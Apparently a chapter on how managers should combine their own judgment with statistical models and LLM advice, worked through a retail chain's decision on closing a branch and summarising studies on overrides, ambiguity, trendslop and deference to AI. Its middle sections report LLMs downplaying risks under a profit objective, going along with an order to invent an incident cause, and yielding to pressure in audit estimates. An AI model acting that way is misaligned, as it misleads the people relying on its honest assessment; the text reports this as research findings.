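The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written medical cases whose correct diagnosis was known. Researchers used over 40,000 diagnoses from medical professionals and five AI models to simulate groups of people, groups of AI models, and mixed groups. The AI groups outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians on average, but the mixed groups were more accurate than either of the others. People and models made different kinds of mistakes, and when the AI failed, a person often knew the answer. The gain was greatest on open-ended questions with many possible answers,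 perhaps because wrong answers are less likely to match than correct ones. The cases were written, so the study doesn't show how such groups would do with real patients.

The venture tournament points the other way, since averaging the best investor's ranking with the best model's gave a worse ranking than the model's own. A little arithmetic shows how both results can be true. Let m be the typical error of the model's sales forecasts (the square root of the average squared error) and e the manager's. Suppose that neither tends to forecast too high or too low and that their errors are unrelated. The typical error of the plain average is then

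√(m² + e²) / 2

This is smaller than m when m² + e² < 4m², or e < √3 × m. Averaging the two estimates therefore improves on the model alone as long as the manager's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the model's. If the model is typically out by 10,000 and she by 15,000, their average is out by about 9,000. If she is out by 20,000, the average is out by about 11,200, and the chain would do better to use the model alone.

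Or it could give her less weight. With 80% on the model and 20% on her, the error in that last case falls to about 8,900, which is lower than the model's error alone. Equal weighting may partly explain the poor result in the tournament, where the investor's forecasts were much weaker than the model's. The gain also shrinks when both forecasts contain the same mistakes, for instance because neither forecast accounts for a competitor about to open nearby. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit of 1.7 falls to 1.3.

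The weights given to the two forecasts can decide whether the branch closes. The average of the model's 0.35 and the area manager's 0.60 is 0.475, well above the threshold of 0.40, so the branch would stay open. With 80% of the weight on the model, the combined forecast is 0.40, and the directors would have no reason to prefer either course on financial grounds alone. They should therefore set the weights from past accuracy before they see the forecasts. A yes-or-no vote would not avoid this problem, because the vote is tied whenever the manager and the model disagree, and whichever side wins ties in effect makes the decision.

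### Using an LLM while forming a view

Managers who consult an LLM ask it questions while they are still making up their minds, and seldom write down their own forecast first to average with the machine's. Kanis and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, tested this kind of use with 348 people who had held jobs involving business strategy decisions. The participants watched Kickstarter videos for two products, listed the pros and cons of each, and picked the one they expected to succeed. One product, a water-filter bottle, reached its funding goal, arrived on time and went on sale in shops. The other, a charging and storage device for power sockets, did none of these.

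The researchers randomly gave some participants a chatbot based on GPT-4o and others none, and gave some three minutes per product and others as long as they liked. These are the shares who picked the bottle:

| | No chatbot | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62% | 66% |
| Time limit | 54% | 65% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the chatbot clearly changed how people saw the problem. When there was no time limit, the average list covered 9.4 categories of argument, such as costs or market size, with the chatbot and 4.1 without it. Lists made with the chatbot were shallower, with 1.6 points per category instead of 2.4. The share of points about matters other than customers and marketing, such as costs and funding, rose from 17% to 42%. People with the chatbot also reported more information overload, felt less ownership of their lists, and remembered fewer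 of the points they had written themselves.

A longer list of considerations is therefore weak evidence of a better forecast. A director who receives a thorough-looking paper on the branch should bear in mind that an LLM makes such a paper easy to produce. The study can't show that chatbots never help, though. Everyone judged the same pair of products, so accuracy depended on a single choice. The researchers also told the chatbot to use only information from the videos, which kept it from inventing facts but also from adding outside knowledge. The gap of roughly 10 points under time pressure is compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 25 points. The researchers didn't test the chatbot alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether people using the chatbot did better than it would have done by itself.

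### When managers override the machine

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's answer. Whether this helps depends on the cases where the person overrides the machine.

Suppose the chain looks back at 100 reviews in which the model answered yes or no to whether a branch would recover, and that all the branches stayed open long enough to find out. The model was right in 80. The manager overrode it in 15 cases. On a yes-or-no question, an override is right exactly when the machine is wrong. Six of hers corrected an error and nine spoiled good advice, so the final answers were right in

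80 + 6 − 9 = 77

cases, and the chain would have done better without her overrides. In general, let A be the number of cases the machine gets right, n the number of overrides and q the share of them that are right. The final number right is

A + qn − (1 − q)n = A + (2q − 1)n

This is more than A only if q is above one half, meaning that more than half of the overrides are right. The manager was right in 6 out of 15 overrides, or 40%.

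The break-even point is the same however accurate the machine is, but it is harder to reach when the machine is more accurate. Random overrides of this model would be right 20% of the time, because the model is wrong in 20 cases out of 100. The manager was right twice as often, so she may have some skill at spotting errors, but she still lowered the total. If the model were right 95% of the time, random overrides would be right only 5% of the time, and she would need to be right ten times as often as chance to break even.

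She might do better by overriding less often. Suppose that in five of the 15 cases she knew a fact that was missing from the model's data, such as a planned road closure, and was right in four of them. In the other ten she had only a general feeling about the branch, and was right in two. If the chain had accepted only the five overrides based on missing facts, it would have been right in 80 + 4 − 1 = 83 cases, better than the model alone. The chain would need to check this rule on new cases, because a search through 15 old ones can easily find a pattern that is due to chance.

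The one-half rule also assumes that all mistakes cost the same. On the earlier figures, keeping a branch open gains 600,000 if it recovers and loses 400,000 if it fails. If the chain had acted on the answers and all 15 overrides had changed "close" to "keep", the six good ones would have gained 3.6 million and the nine bad ones would have lost 3.6 million, so the chain would have broken even. If all 15 had changed "keep" to "close", the six good ones would have saved 2.4 million and the nine bad ones would have cost 5.4 million. To break even, overrides that keep a branch open must be right 40% of the time, and those that close one must be right 60% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues make a related point about radiology and bail, where including a person may be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy, provided that person prevents rare but very serious errors.

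Managers sometimes accept a forecast but override the recommendation based on it. A director may agree that a branch will probably fail and still keep it open because the town has no other grocer. Later sales can't show whether that decision was right, so the chain should record such cases separately and exclude them when counting how often overrides were correct.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied how managers overrode a hiring test at 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Managers saw the rating but could ignore it. The study's main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, because half of the workers left within about three months and the firms had paid for weeks of training. Introducing the test lengthened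 stays by about a quarter.

Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often each manager went against the ratings. For each person hired, they counted one exception for every applicant with a better rating whom the manager passed over, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. Suppose four greens, three yellows and one red apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of three greens, which makes three exceptions. The maximum is ten, from hiring the red and a yellow, so the manager's rate is 0.30. The average rate in the data was 0.22.

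Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average, hires stayed for about 6% less time, even compared with the hires of managers at the same location who had similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better people. Some applicants whom managers passed over were later hired at the same firms, and those rated green stayed about 14% longer than the red-rated applicants whom managers had preferred. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrode the test because of bias or mistakes. They also found no sign that the exceptions produced faster workers.

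The firms did not assign exceptions at random. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow because every green had turned the job down would look as if she had overridden the test. The result still held when the researchers kept only the cases with at least as many greens as jobs. A bigger limit is that these managers hired for simple, uniform jobs and generally didn't supervise the people they chose, so they had little private knowledge to use and few chances to learn from mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers' own impressions may be worth more in skilled jobs, and that restricting all managers' discretion could demoralise them and waste what the good ones know.

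### Why the division keeps changing

Management writers often present a choice between automation, where a machine takes over a task, and augmentation, where people and machines do it together. In *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, Raisch and Krakowski (2021) reviewed three influential business books that recommend augmentation over automation. Raisch and Krakowski accept that a firm has to choose one or the other for a given task at any one moment, but they argue that the two can't be separated over time, because augmentation often produces the knowledge that makes automation possible.

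Firms cannot automate a complex task at the start, because nobody has written down the rules for it. Managers who know the work have to help train the machine by supplying examples, judging its output and rejecting coincidental patterns. If the resulting model proves reliable, the firm can let it run alone. JP Morgan Chase followed these steps in hiring. Experienced HR managers worked with an AI system for a year to find out what predicted good performance at the bank, and removed predictors that were statistically biased or socially objectionable. The bank then automated the assessment of candidates, hoping to make it fairer, faster and more consistent. Raisch and Krakowski give no figures on whether the bank succeeded.

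Their argument fits the override records. If area managers keep overriding the model because of road closures, and are usually right, the chain's analysts can add road closures to the data. The model will then account for them in every branch, including those whose managers never mentioned them, and a road closure will no longer be a good reason for an override. Tasks can also move back from the model to people. If the chain began using its branches as parcel depots too, the old records would be of little use in predicting which branches would survive, and the directors would have reason to take decisions about closing branches away from the model until it had new results to learn from.

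## Stating the problem and asking the machine for options

A forecasting model can assess only the options that somebody gives it. The retail chain's managers will probably turn to an LLM for new options, and its suggestions depend heavily on how they describe the branch.

### From a prompt to a list of options

An LLM writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates how probable each possible next token is, given all the text so far, then picks one and adds it. The probabilities come from training the model first on text, then on examples and ratings that favour answers people find helpful. Many current models write out some working before they answer, but they produce it in the same way.

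A model starts from a prompt, which contains the manager's request, any standing instructions from the company, and any company data the software adds. Often a search program finds passages in the company's files that resemble the request and adds them to the prompt, so the wording of the request also affects which facts the model receives. If a manager asks how to close the branch with the least disruption, the search will probably find the lease and the redundancy policy, and she will get a list of ways to close. If she asks what the chain could do with the site, the search may find an old proposal for a parcel counter, and closing will be one option among several.

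Standing instructions can change a model's assessment of the same facts. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight LLMs on documents from an invented manufacturer. Each document contained an ambiguous warning sign, such as workplace accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters, and a reassuring comment from an internal expert. With no stated objective, the models recommended telling the board in 74.4% of cases. This fell to 60.5% when an added paragraph made profit the primary objective, even though that paragraph also warned against missing material risks. The models also rated the same problems as less severe.

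In a follow-up, telling four of the models to maximise efficiency made them 9.7 percentage points more likely to dismiss the risk, while giving them a safety objective made almost no difference. A competent reviewer could have judged these documents either way, so the models were not necessarily wrong to dismiss the risks. Still, a sentence in a model's settings could affect which problems the directors hear about. Three of the eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, showed almost no effect, so a firm would need to test its own model.

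### Clearing up ambiguity first

Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested whether LLMs can find the vague parts of a management problem, and whether clearing them up improves the advice. They wrote 30 scenarios, ten each for strategic, medium-term and day-to-day decisions. Every scenario contained three of the four kinds of ambiguity in this table, which gives examples from the branch.

| Kind of ambiguity | Meaning | Example |
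|---|---|---|
| Contextual uncertainty | Facts are missing, or the result depends on what others do | "Act before the new retail park affects us" |
| Definition imprecision | A key term has no measure | "Make the branch viable" |
| Knowledge inconsistency | Goals, rules or facts conflict | Policy rules out redundancies, but the budget assumes half the staff |
| Linguistic imprecision | A sentence has two readings | "Review all small and loss-making branches" |

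Four models received definitions and examples of each kind and had to name exactly three kinds per scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95.6% of them right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 92.2%, GPT-5.1 got 87.8% and DeepSeek 3.2 got 83.3%. These scores look better than they are, because a model only had to work out which of the four kinds was absent. A random guess gets this right a quarter of the time and scores three out of three. Otherwise it scores two out of three, so guessing averages

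¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅔ = 0.75

DeepSeek was therefore only about 8 points above chance. It named the wrong set in 15 of the 30 scenarios, while Gemini did so in 4. All four models were good at spotting conflicts and undefined terms. Sentences with two readings were harder, and GPT-5.1 missed 8 of the 22. The models were also told that there were three ambiguities to find, a hint that a manager typing a quick request doesn't give.

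Gemini then wrote questions about the ambiguities, and three management academics answered them. The researchers used the answers to make two clearer versions of each scenario, one with a single ambiguity and one with none. Gemini made a recommendation for every version, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the recommendations from 1 to 5. The average score for keeping to the stated constraints rose from 3.15 with three ambiguities to 4.53 with none. Scores for the reasoning and for whether an experienced executive would agree also rose.

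The score for actionability, meaning how easily a manager could put the advice into practice, hardly changed, so advice based on guesses looked about as ready to use as advice based on answers. In one scenario, a company had to decide how to launch an AI companion that test users were growing attached to. The task mentioned a coming safety summit but not its outcome. Gemini recommended usage limits and warnings, partly because they fitted the summit's "likely outcomes", which it could only guess. After the experts supplied an outcome, Gemini recommended the same thing, with better grounds and a 30-day deadline.

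Constraint scores probably rose partly because a model can follow a limit more easily once somebody has stated it. The scores also depend on the judge. When 16 practising managers scored the advice on ten scenarios, they ranked the answers for keeping to constraints in much the same order as Claude did, but their average score was 4.66, compared with Claude's 3.20. Claude may have been too strict, or managers may overlook broken constraints when the advice is well written.

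### Instructions that a model should challenge

A manager's prompt can be clear and still ask for something impossible or dishonest. The model may go along with it because of sycophancy, the tendency to accept a user's premise or wish that it should challenge. Ozturk Birim and colleagues attribute sycophancy largely to training on human ratings, because people tend to prefer answers that confirm their beliefs.

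They tested the same four models on three flawed instructions, with one scenario for each kind of flaw:

- **An inconsistent goal.** A product meant to relieve a global loneliness epidemic had to achieve "broad market adoption", defined as 100 users in the first month.
- **An impossible assumption.** A company had to move half its bottle customers to tubes without losing any bottle sales.
- **An unethical order.** A manager had to invent a cause for an incident because the customer wanted a report within seven days.

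Claude challenged all three. GPT-5.1 and Gemini accepted the first and refused the third, while DeepSeek accepted all three. Gemini asked for clarification about the bottles, and GPT-5.1 identified the problem but still tried to comply.

Twelve answers are far too few to rank the models. A model that challenges only 37% of flawed instructions would still challenge three out of three about one time in twenty, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. One scenario of each kind can't show whether three of the models generally accept weak targets or just accepted this one. The instruction about bottles isn't strictly impossible either, because the company might find new bottle buyers to replace those who switched.

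A much larger test, on auditing, had more mixed results. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) had nine current models estimate account balances for an invented manufacturer, such as the allowance for customers' bad debts. Someone then told the model, without evidence, that its estimate was too high or too low. Wang analysed the 371 runs in which the documents supported the first estimate. When the client's finance chief called that estimate too high, the models lowered it in only 2 runs, although lowering it would have made the client's profits look better.

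Pressure from the auditor's own firm worked better. When the partner in charge called the estimate too low, the six GPT-6 and Claude models raised it in 25% of runs, compared with 4% when a message only asked them to confirm or revise it. Claude Opus 5.5 raised its estimate for the partner in 2% of runs, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 50%. Two small open-weight models also lowered their estimates for the partner, Gemma 4 31B in 38 of 38 runs and Qwen3.8 27B in 43 of 48. A firm that switches to a smaller model to save money could therefore get one that gives in to pressure much more often.

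Auditing standards include an explicit rule that a client's opinion is not evidence, and Wang found that the models behaved alike where the profession's rules were explicit. No such rule covers a director who is set on closing a branch, so the models may not resist the director's view as they resisted the finance chief's.

Managers can reduce sycophancy by asking questions instead of making statements. *Ask Don't Tell*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared questions with statements that made the same claim. Three models showed almost no sycophancy in response to questions, but scored 24 percentage points higher in response to statements. "I am convinced" produced more sycophancy than "I believe". Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic. The topics were hobbies, relationships and health,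 and each test was a single exchange, so the size of the effect in business is unknown. But the area manager can easily ask whether a repair workshop would make the branch profitable instead of saying that it would.

### Fashionable advice

A clear, neutral question can still get a stock answer. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) looked at what LLMs recommend when a firm must choose between two broad strategies. "Trendslop" is their word for a model's tendency to "opt for buzzy ideas over reasoned solutions", as Levina puts it.

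The study covered seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, puts its size at 15,000 simulations. University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* lists the seven tensions the models had to resolve:

- exploring new business or exploiting the existing one
- centralising or decentralising
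- the short term or the long term
- competing or collaborating
- radical or incremental change
- differentiation (offering something distinctive) or commodification (competing on price)
- automating work or augmenting the people who do it

Nearly all the models favoured differentiation, augmentation and the long term. The researchers varied the type of company, from start-up to conglomerate, and the form of the prompt, for instance by asking for pros and cons first, but better prompts and richer context had only a limited effect. IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* overstates the agreement when it reports near-identical recommendations across systems, because the models differed noticeably on exploring versus exploiting.

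When the researchers did not force a choice, the models often recommended both options, such as being distinctive and being the cheapest. Sometimes a firm can do both, as the chain could by asking for a lower rent and adding a parcel counter. But if the two options compete for the same money, managers still have to decide how much each should get, and that is usually what they disagree about.

The models' choices probably stem from their training text, in which words like "collaboration" and "augmentation" appear in positive contexts and "commodification" does not. The experiment did not test this explanation, since it measured only the choices themselves.

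The order of the options also matters, as it did when LLMs compared business models. Columbia Business School describes an experiment in which LLMs judged which of two sets of items, such as countries, was more similar to a third. Across 5,447 prompts they chose the set listed first 63% of the time, where an unbiased model would have done so half the time. Suppose that a share f of the answers simply followed the first position and the rest split evenly. Then

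f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.63

and f is 0.26, so position alone would have decided about a quarter of the answers. A simpler version with 64,800 trials gave almost the same result.

*The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) reports that newer models are less sensitive to order, but *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, an audit of 42 models, still found order effects when the models picked between two meaningless labels. The effect may well be smaller when the options are real, because the model has more information on which to base its choice.

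### Whether the fashionable answer is wrong

The trendslop experiment did not establish which answers were correct. Perhaps most firms should think long term and avoid price wars, in which case a model that always gives this advice will usually be right.

Suppose that 80 of 100 firms would do best with a long-term strategy and 20 urgently need cash. A model that recommends the long-term strategy to every firm is right 80 times. A second model tailors its recommendation to each firm and is right for three-quarters of each group, or 75 firms (60 + 15). The first model is right more often, but it gives the wrong recommendation to all 20 firms that need cash, while the second identifies 15 of them. If those firms would otherwise go bankrupt, the second model is more valuable. A manager learns nothing about her own firm from the first model, because it gives every firm the same recommendation.

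Conventional advice can still help people. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied private investors who began using an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Their investment shifted by 7.6 percentage points from individual shares towards index funds, which hold a whole market. The expected return they gave up through poor diversification fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among the least diversified. Spreading risk suits almost every small investor, so advice that ignored their differences would have done little harm, but failing branches probably differ more in what they need.

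A manager can test for trendslop by changing one decisive fact and seeing whether the recommendation changes. If a firm will run out of cash in six weeks, that should affect whether a model advises it to think long term. Whether the firm is a conglomerate matters little to that question, so a model may reasonably give the same answer either way. The chain could describe the branch twice, once with a lease that ends in three months and once with a lease that has nine years left. If the model proposes the same five-year repositioning both times, it isn't taking the length of the lease into account.

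*Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, a pilot study of 240 runs on two models, found that specific information about the organisation completely reversed GPT-4o's recommendation. The study is small and its models are no longer new, so it hardly overturns the larger study's findings, but it suggests that the kind of context matters as well as the amount.

### How a good forecaster can give generic advice

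The best LLMs' success in the venture tournament is compatible with trendslop because the tasks differ. In the tournament, the models compared specific products described in detail, whereas in the trendslop study they chose between two broad kinds of strategy, with much less detail to separate them.

A fixed bias can also cancel out in a ranking. If a model overrates every innovative plan by the same amount, the bias won't change how it ranks ten innovative plans, but it will skew any comparison between an innovative plan and a cost-cutting one.

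Models may also handle forecasts and choices differently. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had LLMs choose between a safe and a risky investment after viewing images unrelated to the returns. Pleasant images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points, yet the models' stated probabilities that the risky investment was good barely changed and stayed close to the correct values. *Behavioral Economics of AI* reports a similar difference. Large advanced models often gave rational answers about what was likely, but their answers about preferences became more like people's as the models advanced.

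It therefore makes sense to ask an LLM what would happen under each option before asking which it recommends. The branch managers could ask what each option would cost, what would have to be true for it to break even, and how likely that is. They could then check the figures against the chain's records and apply their own threshold.

If the chain already has a sound rule for turning a forecast into a decision, it should put the rule in the prompt. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, tested LLMs on a standard stock-ordering problem, in which a shop loses money on unsold goods and misses sales when it runs out. Like people, the models ordered too much of some goods and too little of others, and they adjusted their orders to recent demand even more than people do. Liu and colleagues recommend structured prompts with explicit rules.

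### When competitors ask the same model

Generic advice carries a further risk if competitors receive it too. Suppose that three chains each have a weak shop in the same town, and an LLM advises each of them to add a café. A café needs 400 customers a week to break even, and the town can supply 900. Two cafés would get 450 each, but if all three chains followed the advice, each café would get only 300 and lose money. Advice to buy index funds doesn't have this problem, at least when only a few private investors follow it.

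Firms that follow the same advice also share its mistakes. If five chains each have a 20% chance of misjudging whether shoppers will return to town centres, and they judge independently, all five will be wrong about once in 3,000 times. If they all follow one model with the same 20% chance of error, they will all be wrong one time in five. The World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) argues that having different data may not protect firms if the same models organise it. It is an opinion article and doesn't measure how similar firms' strategies have become.

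Models from different makers share some leanings. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 LLMs chose between pieces of advice that reflected the values of different world regions. All 17 picked the Nordic style most often, at about twice the rate expected by chance. But this was only 20% of choices on average, so they usually chose another style. How far firms are converging is unknown, since they also differ in their staff, money and local knowledge, and can ignore the advice.

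### Asking for options at the branch

The chain should collect its managers' own ideas before they see the machine's. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 experienced data analysts worked with an AI agent on a policy recommendation. At four points, a coin flip determined which of two defensible choices the agent would favour, without the analysts' knowledge. They went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, and more than half felt afterwards that the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. The trial did not test whether writing down their own view first would have helped, but doing so would at least have left a record of what they thought before they saw the agent's choice.

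The following procedure combines these findings. Some steps have stronger evidence than others, and none of these studies tested the whole sequence. It would take much of a day, which is reasonable when deciding on a closure but too long for a stock order.

1. **State the aim and the constraints.** The managers might write: "We want options that could bring this branch to break-even within two years, at a total risk of no more than 300,000. The lease ends in March. We have promised staff three months' notice of any closure." They should leave out which option they favour, and say which constraints are fixed and which are only preferences.

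2. **Have the model list the ambiguities before it offers any options.** It may ask whether "break-even" includes the branch's share of head-office costs. Suppose the branch makes 50,000 a year before that share, which is 80,000. It then either makes 50,000 or loses 30,000, depending on the answer.

3. **Answer the questions.** Where nobody knows the answer, the managers should say so and ask for options under each possibility. Otherwise the model may fill the gap with a guess.

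4. **Collect people's options.** The directors, the area manager and some of the branch staff each write down their ideas separately. Only then does the chain ask the model for its list, in a conversation that doesn't include theirs, and combine the two.

5. **Compare the options in both orders.** If the model prefers the smaller unit when it comes first and the repair workshop when that comes first, the managers should treat the result as a tie.

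6. **Request the strongest case for the unfashionable option.** Here that might be closing at once, or becoming the cheapest shop in town. A fresh conversation keeps the model's earlier recommendation out of the prompt. The case may be weak, but the managers will have seen it before they reject it.

7. **Ask what is missing from the list.** The model may suggest subletting half the floor or sharing the site with another retailer. Its answer draws on the same training as the first list, so the managers should put the question to other people as well. If several of the options amount to watching staff more closely, they could ask the staff what they would do instead. They should also ring the landlord, who may already know of a tenant for half the space.

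## Weighing the machine's advice

When the model recommends one of the options, the area manager must decide how much weight to give it. She can go wrong by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice, and a remedy for one error can easily cause more of the other. For instance, if the directors warn her that the software makes mistakes, she may become warier of its good recommendations as well as its bad ones. The chain therefore needs to know how often its managers make each error.

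### Two rates instead of one

The manager made both errors in the 100 branch reviews used earlier to count overrides. The model was right about 80 branches and wrong about 20. She followed 71 of the 80 good recommendations, or 89%, and 14 of the 20 bad ones, or 70%. If she had overridden the model at random, she would have followed good and bad recommendations at about the same rate, but her rates are 19 points apart.

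A firm that records only how often its managers agree with the software gets a single figure, here 85%. The same 85 agreements are compatible with very different results:

| Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Branches judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 95 |
| 71 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 77 |
| 68 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 71 |
| 65 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 65 |

The row with 77 shows the manager's own record. If she had chosen her 15 overrides at random, she would have got 71 on average.

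Even an excellent manager would follow some of the 20 bad recommendations, because sound advice to close a branch will sometimes turn out wrong. The 70% also comes from only 20 cases, so her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

### Aversion and appreciation

Psychologists have found that people sometimes favour and sometimes resist advice from algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to forecast outcomes such as how well MBA students had done, using information from their applications. A statistical model made the same forecasts. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model forecast, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

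Logg, Minson and Moore found something close to the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants estimated things such as the weight of a person in a photograph, then received advice and could revise their estimate. The advice was the same for everyone, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. A standard way to measure its influence is the weight on advice:

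w = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the area manager starts at 0.60, sees the model's 0.35 and moves to 0.50, the weight she gives the advice is w = −0.10 / −0.25 = 0.4. She would need a weight of at least 0.8 to come down to the closure threshold of 0.40. Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

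The two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Dietvorst's participants avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, whereas Logg's had seen no mistakes. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. People who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than others did, which made them less accurate. The area manager has years of experience and remembers the branches the model got wrong, so she may well be more likely to reject good advice than someone trying a new chatbot.

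People may still misjudge an AI's advice when they can see how confident it is. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes fact-checkers who were shown an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone, because they sometimes overrode it even when it was 95% confident.

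### Executives and the Nvidia share price

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price one month ahead. Everyone saw a chart of the recent price and made a private forecast. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the share in small groups and others to consult ChatGPT on their own. Afterwards everyone made a second forecast.

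Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that the ChatGPT group raised its price forecasts by $5.11 on average, while the discussion group lowered its forecasts by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts had proved less accurate than its original ones, and the discussion group's had proved more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to forecast a price with decimals, which the researchers treat as a sign of overconfidence.

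The accuracy result is weaker than it seems, because everyone was forecasting the same price on the same day. The two groups began with similar forecasts. If F is the average first forecast, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts averaged about F + 5.11 and the other group's about F − 2.20, with a midpoint of F + 1.46. If Nvidia's price had finished above that midpoint, the ChatGPT group's average would have been closer. The price often moves by far more than these amounts in a month, so the same experiment a few weeks earlier or later could have favoured ChatGPT.

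The shift in the forecasts is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on what the share did next. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT, which had no live market data, extended the past rise into the future, and that its detailed, confident answers impressed the executives. Colleagues may have made each other more cautious, partly because nobody wanted to look naive. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately. It also had no group that reconsidered their forecasts alone, so discussion itself may account for some of the difference.

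### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) set out to measure "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator to do a sum, where the person is still doing the reasoning. They used puzzles with definite answers, which make it possible to judge whether someone should have spotted bad advice. A share price prediction wouldn't allow this, because nobody knows the answer when the advice arrives.

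Each of the seven puzzles has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, at random, with a short rationale. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

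The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach unaided. The group without a chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to one got 71.0% right when it gave correct answers and 31.5% when it gave wrong ones, so good advice gained about 25 points and bad advice cost about 14. With a chatbot that was wrong roughly half the time, people still did slightly better overall than people without one. If they went on treating it the same way, a chatbot would raise scores as long as it was right more than

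14.3 / (14.3 + 25.2) = 36%

of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible.

The results for confidence are more worrying. People with the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those without it, and their confidence didn't clearly fall as they received more wrong answers. A director who asks the area manager how sure she is may therefore learn little about whether the advice she relied on was good.

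A 30-second limit made people worse at the puzzles in general but didn't reliably change how well they told right advice from wrong. Payment and feedback did change it in the third experiment, which had 450 people online. Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The table compares their rates with the area manager's.

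| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area manager (invented) | 88.8% | 70.0% | 18.8 |
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

People with the bonus and feedback followed more of the good advice and less of the bad, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Because the experiment introduced the two measures together, it can't show which one mattered. Bonuses cost money, but feedback would be harder for the chain to copy because the chain waits a year to learn whether a branch has recovered.

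These findings come from puzzles with little at stake, but a study of hiring found similar deference in a task closer to a manager's job. In the study, 528 people read CVs and chose candidates to interview across 1,526 scenarios (TechRepublic, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*). *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) reports that participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations. When they had biased recommendations, their choices closely followed the AI's, whichever group it favoured. A single biased recommendation can look ordinary, and the bias may show only when somebody counts the choices over many vacancies.

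### Advice that comes with reasons

In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether software helps people judge its advice by giving reasons. They worked with MIT Solve, an organisation that runs competitions for projects with social aims. The screeners, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers from its community, read 48 real entries to a health competition and decided which were good enough for the next round. They made some decisions without AI and others with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, either alone or with a written rationale.

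Across 3,002 decisions, Lane and Boussioux (2025) found that seeing an AI recommendation made screeners 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI. The effect was strongest when the AI advised rejection. Adding a rationale made screeners 12 percentage points more likely to follow the advice on criteria open to interpretation, but made no significant difference on factual criteria.

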